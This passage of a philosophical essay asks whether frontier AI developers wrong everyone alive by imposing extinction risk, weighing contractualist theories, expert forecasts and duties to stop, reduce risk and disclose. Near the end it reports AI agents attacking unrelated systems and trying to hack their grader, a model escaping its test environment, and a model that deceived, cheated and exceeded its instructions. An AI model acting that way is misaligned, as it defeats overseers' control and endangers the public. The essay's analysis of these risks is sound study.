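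Jones does not claim to know the right coefficient, and says he aims to explain the economic forces. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's models rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. An extra decade of healthy life is worth a lot even to someone who has everything money can buy. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on AI's medical benefits. A developer that mainly sells coding assistants can't assume that selling more of them brings those benefits closer at an acceptable risk.

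The results also depend on which choices a model allows. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's work to include pauses for safety. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was the best choice under some of the assumptions.

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger lay within the next two decades, spending 5% of national income a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% a year was worthwhile, even ignoring future generations.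 He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

A developer that defends its work by weighing benefits against risks must also apply that method to safety measures. If a cheap precaution or a short delay would greatly reduce the danger, the benefits of AI do not justify skipping it, because people could have nearly all of those benefits at a lower risk.

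### Whether better prospects cancel a complaint

Even if the developers' optimism is correct and their work improves the farmer's prospects, she may still object that they gambled with her life. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, offers a theory on which she might have no complaint.

Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together, so no number of headaches can outweigh one person's death. Frick judges each complaint by the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains Frick's main example before criticising the theory. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

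About 1,000 children would die if doctors chose the riskier vaccine. Someone who looked only at the worst outcome for any child would therefore choose paralysis for all of them. Frick chooses the riskier vaccine. A guardian who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose it for her, and the same is true of every other child. Afterwards, the doctors could honestly tell each family, including the bereaved, that they had done what was best for that child on the information they had.

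Developers could tell the farmer something similar only if superintelligence improved everyone's prospects. Rüger describes a third vaccine that would also leave 1,000 children to die, but doctors can identify these children in advance by their genes. Frick rejects it because nobody could tell those children that it was in their interest. Some of the people who would lose from AI can also be identified. A monk who would refuse any treatment to prolong his life faces the danger without the main benefit. If success adds only 20 years, a 25% risk makes the farmer's grandson worse off. On Frick's theory, these people still have a complaint, which has to be compared with the complaints of those who would lose by waiting.

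That comparison can have strange results. In another of Frick's examples, a mine's owners can either rescue one trapped miner or make the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick favours the rescue, because a man facing certain death has a stronger claim than anyone facing a small risk. By that reasoning, if only superintelligence could save a dying man, his claim to a quick launch might be stronger than any healthy person's claim against a 10% risk of extinction. His claim alone could then justify exposing eight billion people to that risk.

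Frick does not think contractualism alone should settle such cases. He concedes that his theory "goes too far" in a case with 1,000 other miners, where the rescue would mean about twenty more deaths on average, and that the greater loss of life should count. He could surely say the same about a 10% risk of extinction. Rüger replies that a theory is not worth much by itself if we have to bring in other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

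In Rüger's main objection, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. A bystander must decide whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the heavy ones, whose splinters will permanently but mildly disfigure the 25 people inside. If the bystander can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that she should be spared.

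If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Rüger scores full health at 10, disfigurement at 9.5 and death at 0. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the other boxes, so under Frick's theory we should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why hiding the victim should make the killing acceptable. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* avoids this result because it does not discount a complaint merely because nobody knows whose it is.

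The objection seems weaker when the danger is extinction, because everyone effectively shares the same fate and nobody survives at anyone else's expense. It is stronger when people's fates would differ, for example if an AI takeover killed half of humanity, or if success gave centuries of life to those who could pay and nothing to the farmer. Her prospects might look good on average only because nobody had asked whether people like her would get the medicine.

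Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. On that view, better prospects might weaken the farmer's complaint without removing it. Even if a gamble is justified, its victims may be owed compensation, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that theories like Frick's cannot explain why.

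### A fair system of risk-taking

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) objects to adding up different people's gains and losses as though they all belonged to one person. He gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole gains more from the factory than it loses in health, but the neighbours bear all the health risk and get only a small share of the money. The factory would pass a standard risk-benefit analysis, because such an analysis ignores who gains and who loses.

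In another example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send him and ten if they release the gas. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman, because that would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

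He also doubts that averages are a good guide to events that happen only once. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, they will actually save about 100 people a year, because chance largely evens out over so many accidents. Chance doesn't even out in a single event, such as a nuclear war or an attempt at superintelligence that might end in extinction. People would either live for centuries or die together, with no chance to try again, so an average gain of 52 years doesn't describe what each person would receive.

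On Hansson's view, others may override a person's prima facie right not to be exposed to risk only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. If Bostrom is right, superintelligence might be to the farmer's advantage, but that would not make the system equitable, which Hansson also requires.

Road traffic comes fairly close to meeting the criterion, because drivers endanger one another and all of them use the roads. Governments set speed limits for everyone and can change them if too many people die. Traffic is not perfectly fair, since pedestrians bear more danger than they cause, but the farmer can see what she gets in return for the risk.

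It is much harder to say what AI developers offer the farmer in return. Their investors and staff stand to become rich if the work goes well, and customers already have useful products. Bostrom himself notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, and that the leading country's citizens might benefit more than others. She has no claim on any of these gains. She may eventually get better medicine, as people in poor and remote places often do some years after everyone else, but no arrangement guarantees it. She also does not expose the developers to any comparable danger.

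A developer might count benefits that no living person would receive. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many people in the industry lean towards total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of well-being, and that they might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of happy AIs. It quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior.

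That is one researcher's estimate, and much of the article's other evidence is friendships, marriages and past membership of the effective altruism movement, which are poor predictors of what anyone would do. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. But its warning does identify a limit on the reply from expected benefit, because developers can't tell the farmer that they are gambling for her sake if the benefits that justify the gamble go to future AIs.

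The way developers make decisions also counts against them, because the companies that choose how fast to go are among those with the most to gain from going faster. Hansson writes that it makes a moral difference whether someone trying to earn a fortune risks their own life or somebody else's. Developers risk their own lives as well as the farmer's, which is better than risking only hers. But they chose the gamble, know more about it than she does, and would keep most of the immediate profits.

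The farmer also can't refuse the gamble. A system of risk-taking need not give every person a veto to be fair, but people who can't leave it have more reason to want a say in how it works. Governments could make AI development fairer by giving people outside the industry real power over its pace and guaranteeing them a share of what it produces. Until they do, AI development fails Hansson's test at a 10% risk, even if the farmer would have been wise to accept the gamble.

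## The reply that the estimates are unsettled

The size of the risk determines whether building AI is more like driving to the shops or playing Russian roulette, and whether the benefits could justify it. A developer may reply that nobody knows how large the risk is, and that the stated probabilities are guesses, which are too weak to show that anyone is wronging eight billion people.

### Where a probability could come from

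Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue for this reply in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider the usual ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and conclude that none works for AI.

Most risk estimates come from counting past cases, as when an insurer predicts a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once, but these reveal little about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that a trend line drawn through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny probability of extinction, but that estimate would apply to existing AI rather than to superintelligence.

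A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can estimate how big an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when the danger would arise during an 18-month sprint, and places three quarters of it in the second half of the rise in capability. But the overall chance of catastrophe, 75% at full speed or 40% under a stricter safety regime, is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's equations spread that chance over time and can't be used to check whether it is right.

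That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. The AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave a median of 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

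Narayanan and Kapoor show why the usual test of a forecaster, her track record, fails for rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The second will exaggerate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she is worse. By their formula, the number needed grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε is her lowest forecast. If she never went below 10%, about 10,000 forecasts would be enough. So the argument casts more doubt on a claim of 1% than on a claim of 10%, though hardly anyone has made even 10,000 forecasts.

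They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they think AI can change the world, and among those who work on its safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Averaging their answers would not remove a bias they share.

People also mean different things by "doom", which is one reason their estimates differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports individual estimates ranging from effectively zero to 99.9%, the latter from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

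After Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She also wrote that Hubinger's 10% estimate was for extinction by 2030, but he had given it for the next decade. The error doesn't affect her argument, but it shows how easily people lose track of what an estimate covers when they repeat it.

These arguments are persuasive against anyone who treats 10% as a measurement. It is less clear how they bear on the charge against developers, because Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using the forecasts in public policy, and allow that the forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers". They think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The farmer could appeal to the same principle, since developers are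 also acting on a controversial belief, that the risk is worth taking, and she has more to lose than a company prevented from releasing a model.

### What surveys of experts can settle

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what "catastrophe" means here. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

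The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's questions steer people's answers. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that researchers answered four differently worded questions about extinction or something like it, and that the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. This makes it unlikely that one odd phrase produced the result, but raising extinction at all may still make people take it more seriously than they otherwise would.

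A survey by University College London seems to point the other way, but it is compatible with the AI Impacts survey. The London team questioned more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Karanam, a member of the team, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answer is mostly no. But a researcher can put extinction at 5%, expect AI to do more good than harm, and worry most about deepfakes because they are already here. About 4% of the people the London team approached replied, against 15% for AI Impacts, so most researchers' opinions are missing from both surveys.

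It is also hard to say who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, so a broad sample of AI researchers includes many who have not studied the question. But the people who have studied it most are often those who were already worried about it, and this selection can have a large effect on estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the event began.

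For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used a more elaborate method, a Delphi study in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the risks, including 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and by eight points to 9% for misalignment.

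Nobody can infer a chance of extinction from these numbers, even though they look more alarming than Hubinger's because they cover half the time. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and one very bad hurricane can cost that much. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of what experts believe, and warn against taking 18 risks of 10% to mean that some catastrophe is nearly certain, because the risks are probably correlated. The study's margin of error, 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, shows only how precisely it measured the panel's average opinion.

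*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes the newest survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is better evidence of what researchers want than of how likely they think a catastrophe is, since someone who puts the risk at 1% might want a slowdown and someone who puts it at 20% might oppose one.

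*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that put the 2023 question to 241 models from 33 developers and got answers of about 10%. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the uncertainty, mostly upwards. Since the models learned from human writing, including years of argument about p(doom), their answers are closer to a restatement of that debate than to a new opinion.

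None of these studies can establish that the true figure is 5% rather than 0.5%, but they make it hard for a developer to say that no competent person would take the danger seriously.

### Acting without a reliable figure

People who doubt an estimate sometimes go on to act as if the risk were zero. That is a mistake, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the right figure is Yann LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, and only a 10% chance that it is Hubinger's 10%. The probability it should act on is

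0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.01%

This is roughly the risk that the passenger refused in the taxi. Someone who is fairly sure that Hubinger is wrong still arrives at a substantial overall estimate, because even a small chance that Hubinger's high figure is right raises the estimate well above the tiny figure they think more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the 90% and the 10% are hunches too. But a developer can't avoid having some view of the risk. If it carries on as though there were no danger, it is in effect treating the high estimates as certainly wrong, with no better evidence than the people who made them have. One reader of the essay made a similar point against its claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, since it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about what would increase a risk that nobody can estimate.

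Another reader raised a problem that is more useful to developers. Asteroids would threaten the Earth whether or not anyone tried to deflect them, so astronomers can estimate the natural danger separately from the human response. With AI, the companies that create the danger also work on controlling it, as part of making a product that does what customers want. When people state a probability of doom, it is therefore unclear what they assume about those efforts. The charge depends on how much risk developers' present work adds, and none of the stated probabilities measures that separately. A company could believe that catastrophe is 10% likely and that its own work this year has added a tenth of a percentage point. That might be true, but the company would have to argue for it, because general uncertainty is no more reason to choose a small number than a large one.

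### If the belief is false

If the true risk is negligible but a developer sincerely puts it at 10%, the developer is still reckless in one sense. Rowe gives the similar example of Beth, who fires at Adam without knowing that the round is a blank. Most people would think Adam was entitled to be furious, and having only a rough idea of the odds wouldn't excuse Beth. Paul Christiano likewise had no model behind his first figures, but a belief can guide what someone does, and reflect on them, even if no model supports it.

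The contrary view is that an act doesn't wrong anyone merely because the person doing it mistakenly believes it is dangerous. A man who is convinced that his singing causes earthquakes, and sings anyway, is also reckless given what he believes, and his friends might think less of him for it. But he hasn't wronged anyone in the nearest city.

The difference seems to be that Beth had good reason for her belief and the singer had none. If so, a belief in danger gives other people a complaint only when the evidence supports it at least to some extent. That rules out the most extreme form of the charge, that a developer wrongs the world merely by fearing its own product. But developers cannot defend themselves just by saying that the estimates are unsettled, because they have some evidence of danger. They have watched their models break out of testing environments, and they know that many of their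 colleagues take extinction seriously. This evidence may not support exactly 10%, but it makes their position much more like Beth's than the singer's.

Someone who judges complaints strictly by the facts will disagree about Beth and can't yet decide the charge against AI developers. But even on that view, the most developers could honestly say is that they hope they will turn out to have been innocent.

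A developer's own estimate also limits the defences it can use. LeCun can consistently say that talk of a 10% risk is baseless, but an executive who has publicly put the risk at 25% can't cite LeCun in his defence unless LeCun has persuaded him.

### Who has to show that the risk is small

Häggström puts the current risk in double digits and accepts that people can contest this. But he thinks "the onus should be on the AI developers" to show convincingly, before they deploy a system, that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor think that because people use high estimates to argue for laws that restrict freedom, those people must justify the estimates and answer the suspicion that they are inflated.

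These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what developers may do and the other is about what the state may force them to do. Suppose a man hears a rumour that his neighbour keeps explosives in the cellar. The rumour may not be enough to justify a police search, but the neighbour still owes him an honest answer, because the neighbour put the explosives there and knows how they are stored, while the man can only guess. AI developers are in much the same position, since they have better access to their models than anyone else and choose whether to build the next one. The experts in the Delphi study also judged developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public most exposed to them.

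Häggström concedes that the risk can't be brought down to zero, and asks only for evidence that it is small. A rule requiring proof of safety would be open to the objection that no new technology could meet it. Nobody could have proved in 1825 that railways were safe, and such a rule would have left people poorer and sicker. But makers of drugs and aircraft already have to provide evidence that the risk is small, and they do so by starting where a failure would be limited, with a few volunteers or a single test flight. The early railways killed people too, but one crash couldn't kill everybody, and engineers learned from the crashes.

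The objection is stronger for superintelligence itself. If the feared outcome is a permanent loss of control, nobody can run a small trial of it and learn from the result. Developers can test weaker systems, but a stronger one may behave differently or recognise the test. The burden may therefore be impossible to meet for now, and requiring developers to meet it would amount to a ban until the science improves. Someone who thinks superintelligence would save millions of lives a year has a reason to reject so strict a standard. But the standard is hard to meet because of the technology, not because it demands an unreasonable degree of certainty. It is reasonable for people to object if developers can't offer good evidence that the chance of killing everyone is below even 1%.

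The nuclear test of July 1945 is the closest thing to a precedent. In their reassuring report on whether it could ignite the atmosphere, which Häggström quotes, the physicists still acknowledged an "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The report is dated 1946, so nobody in charge could have read that sentence before the test, but by Häggström's account the doubt already existed.

Suppose the physicists had instead put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 10%. Setting off the bomb would then have been monstrous, and learning later that the atmosphere could not have caught fire would have brought relief without excusing the decision. If the real decision was defensible, it was because the physicists' theory of nuclear reactions was good enough to make the fear look far-fetched. Häggström finds the caution in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 "eerily similar" to theirs. The wording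 is similar, but OpenAI had weaker grounds for its decision, since it had tests of one model's abilities and nothing like a theory of what such systems can do.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Perhaps developers don't believe their own figures. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies have found a new way to escape regulation. American tobacco executives met in 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to ask for more research. AI executives instead talk about a future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control the technology.

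Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, the President of the European Commission echoed warnings that AI could cause extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the act.

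This shows that the warnings may have been useful to the companies, but not that the companies made them up. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked. He also attributes the May 2023 statement on extinction to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, although a non-profit organised it. Musk's failure to pause is good evidence of hypocrisy but weaker evidence that he disbelieved the warnings, since people who fear an AI race often take part in it anyway.

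Some of the later evidence also fits the theory badly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. An industry that only wanted governments to leave it alone would be unlikely to ask for this. Still, the signatories are asking for the means to slow down later, which requires little of them now.

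Shendruk makes the related complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, and points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents. She may be right, but a warning can be sincere even if it distracts people and profits the speaker.

Suppose an executive says 25% in public and privately believes 0.1%. The charge that he knowingly imposes a substantial risk becomes much weaker, but he can instead be charged with deceiving the public. He wrongs the people who relied on his lie, such as a parent who lost sleep, a legislator who neglected deepfakes, or an engineer who took a job with him to help prevent the end of the world. The lie doesn't wrong the farmer, who never heard it, but she could still complain of negligence if the evidence pointed to a serious danger that he had talked about for effect and never investigated.

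He might also be lying by understating the risk. Someone who privately believes it is 40% could say 10% to sound reasonable or to avoid alarming investors, and would then be guilty of more than his public statements suggest.

### The charge at 0.1%, 1% and 10%

Nobody can settle the figure, so it matters how much of the charge depends on it. Suppose that nobody has consented, and that each percentage is the chance of extinction that developers' present work adds, on the best reading of the evidence.

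| | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 8 million | 80 million | 800 million |
| The farmer's expected loss of life, if extinction came at once | 11 days | Nearly 4 months | 3 years |
| Longest delay worth accepting to remove the risk, if superintelligence would prevent every death | About 7 weeks | About 15 months | About 13 years |
| Is the risk too small to need justifying? | Probably not, but it is close | No | No |
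| Could expected benefits justify it? | Quite possibly | Only with fair shares and no safer route | Very doubtful |
| Does the complaint about unchecked power survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The assumptions behind the row on delay are generous to developers.

If the risk is 0.1%, the charge in its full form probably fails. Spread over ten years, that is about the most risk that British regulators let a nuclear site impose on one neighbour, though it is ten times their limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more. If a developer kept reducing the risk and its work did benefit the farmer, it could plausibly deny that exposing her to the risk wronged her. She could still object that a few companies had decided the matter among themselves, or that they had skipped an easy precaution. Even on the generous assumptions above, a month's delay would be worth accepting if it removed the whole risk.

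At a 1% risk, developers can no longer compare themselves to motorists. They need the benefits of AI to justify their work, and those benefits have to reach the people at risk. They also need to explain why they can't wait. If a year's delay would remove most of the danger, the lives that superintelligence might save in that year are not a good enough reason to continue.

If the risk is 10%, nearly every theory on which exposing people to risk can wrong them supports the charge. A defender of the developers would have to show that people are better off with the gamble, that no safer route was available, and that a fair system could impose it on people who never agreed. The first may be true. The second is hard to believe when a delay of years would be worth accepting, and the third is false at present.

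The uncertainty therefore matters most between 0.1% and 1%, where whether developers have a serious defence depends on the exact figure. It matters less for developers who have given estimates of 10% or more. They can't claim the excuses available at 0.1% unless they have since found evidence good enough to change their minds.

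## What would be owed now: stopping, reducing and disclosing

Suppose at least some frontier AI developers wrong everyone alive by continuing their present work. A man standing on a stranger's foot on a crowded bus owes her an apology, but he has to move his foot first. Apologising without moving makes things worse, because it shows her that he knows he is standing on her foot. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility put the duties of states in the same order, requiring a state first to end a wrongful act that is still going on and then to make reparation.

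The duty to stop comes first because it is the original duty, and the developer still has it despite breaching it. It applies even if nobody has been hurt. Stopping also comes first because nobody can settle what would make up for a wrong that grows every day.

The other duties follow in rough order of importance. A developer that can't stop at once must make its work less dangerous in the meantime. It must also tell people what it knows, because an acknowledgement means little to people who don't know what they were exposed to, and outsiders can't make good decisions about a danger they can't see. A company need not finish one duty before it starts the next. It could publish a risk estimate within a day, even though winding down a training programme might take weeks.

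### Stopping or slowing

Only the work that adds substantially to the risk has to stop. Over the coming year, that would mean not training models more capable than today's and not using existing models to build their successors. The charge gives no reason to withdraw a translation tool that has worked harmlessly for a year. A developer would also need to keep enough staff to guard the models it already has. It would fulfil the duty if it stopped the dangerous work and resumed it only when it had evidence of safety that could convince outsiders.

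Slowing down only partly fulfils the duty. A developer that takes four years instead of two to build a dangerous system imposes the same risk later, unless it uses the extra time to make the system safer.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously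 wrong".

But Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In the November sequel, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Häggström's rule would instead have a developer wait until it can show that the risk is small.

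Anthropic's first steps have been its six-week delay and its two-week wait before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters's observation that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

These delays are a small burden for anyone who takes the danger seriously. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death, a six-week delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.09 percentage points, and a 90-day delay if it cut the risk by 0.19 points. Six weeks is only about a ninth of the shorter delay that Amodei himself thinks would make a great difference.

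OpenAI also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its testing environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published on 18 August. The company launched GPT-6 Astra the next month. It may have trained that model before the pause, but customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks much more is necessary. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. If he is right about the time required, a company that delays for six weeks has fulfilled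 very little of its duty.

### Reducing the risk

A developer that keeps working must at least make the work as safe as it reasonably can. It could hold itself to the same standard as British nuclear operators, who can't skip a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. That would mean testing a model before staff rely on it, giving up models that fail, and showing outsiders which precautions it rejected and why.

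OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer giving something up. The company had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Customers want persistence, so the model's faults may have been closely connected to one of its selling points.

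The cancellation was a real sacrifice. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI gave up only the release. It had already built and run the model, and it kept whatever it learned from doing so. It had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter. The decision considerably reduced the risk from one model but did very little to stop the development of more capable ones.

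Figures for safety spending are scarce. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks, but doesn't say what fraction. Pledges can't replace accounts of actual spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team within a year.

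A precise figure would still show only what a company had spent, but the farmer needs to know how much safer she is. Even 1% of American national income, which most of Jones's scenarios would justify spending each year, is roughly $300 billion, several times what Anthropic raised from its share sale. A developer could not pay that much alone, but this does not excuse it for paying only a little.

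### Telling people what is known

AI developers know more about the danger than the people they expose to it. To fulfil its duty to inform those people, a company would have to publish its estimate of the risk, the outcomes and period the estimate covers, and how much of the risk comes from its own work. If it had no estimate it trusted, it would have to say so and explain why it was going ahead. It would also have to report dangerous incidents and disclose when it was using a stronger model than the public had seen.

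California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some of this. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk to include much more than extinction or permanent loss of control, so an incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people could qualify.

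New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is about what Anthropic might pay one senior researcher.

A developer could obey both laws without telling the farmer much. Neither law makes a company state how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. California's incident reports go to a state office and are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies may also redact what they publish, and Anthropic published its August risk report with redactions. Some secrecy is justified, because details of an attack could help somebody repeat it. That reason does not justify withholding the overall probability of catastrophe, which would help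 no attacker.

Companies have sometimes gone further than the law requires, as Anthropic did when it disclosed its unreleased Model 2. OpenAI confirmed its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra only after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

### Acknowledging the wrong

Developers often warn of danger, but to acknowledge the wrong, a company would have to tell people that it had put them at risk without their consent and that it should not have done so. It can't write to all eight billion people, so a public statement in many languages would have to do.

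No leading developer appears to have made one. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has "made many mistakes" in handling the tension between leading the field and speeding it up, but believes its record validates the overall strategy. He comes closer in September, when he calls building the technology too fast "reckless" and says that companies must slow down. Together, these remarks suggest that the industry had been reckless for at least some of the summer, though he does not draw that conclusion.

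OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman wrote with Greg Brockman on 30 November, says that superintelligence needs limits so that people stay in control. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, replies, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The criticism is fair, because Altman discusses the danger as though he were a bystander. Yet the same essay calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Someone who thinks that his work is imperative can't sincerely apologise for it, so an acknowledgement of wrongdoing will probably have to wait until a company has changed its mind.

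### Submitting to others' decisions

If part of the wrong is that a few companies decide how much danger everyone else will face, ending that part requires giving someone else the power to overrule them, however wisely they decide. Karpf (2026) makes this objection to Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and would take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". He grants that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed it wants to help set.

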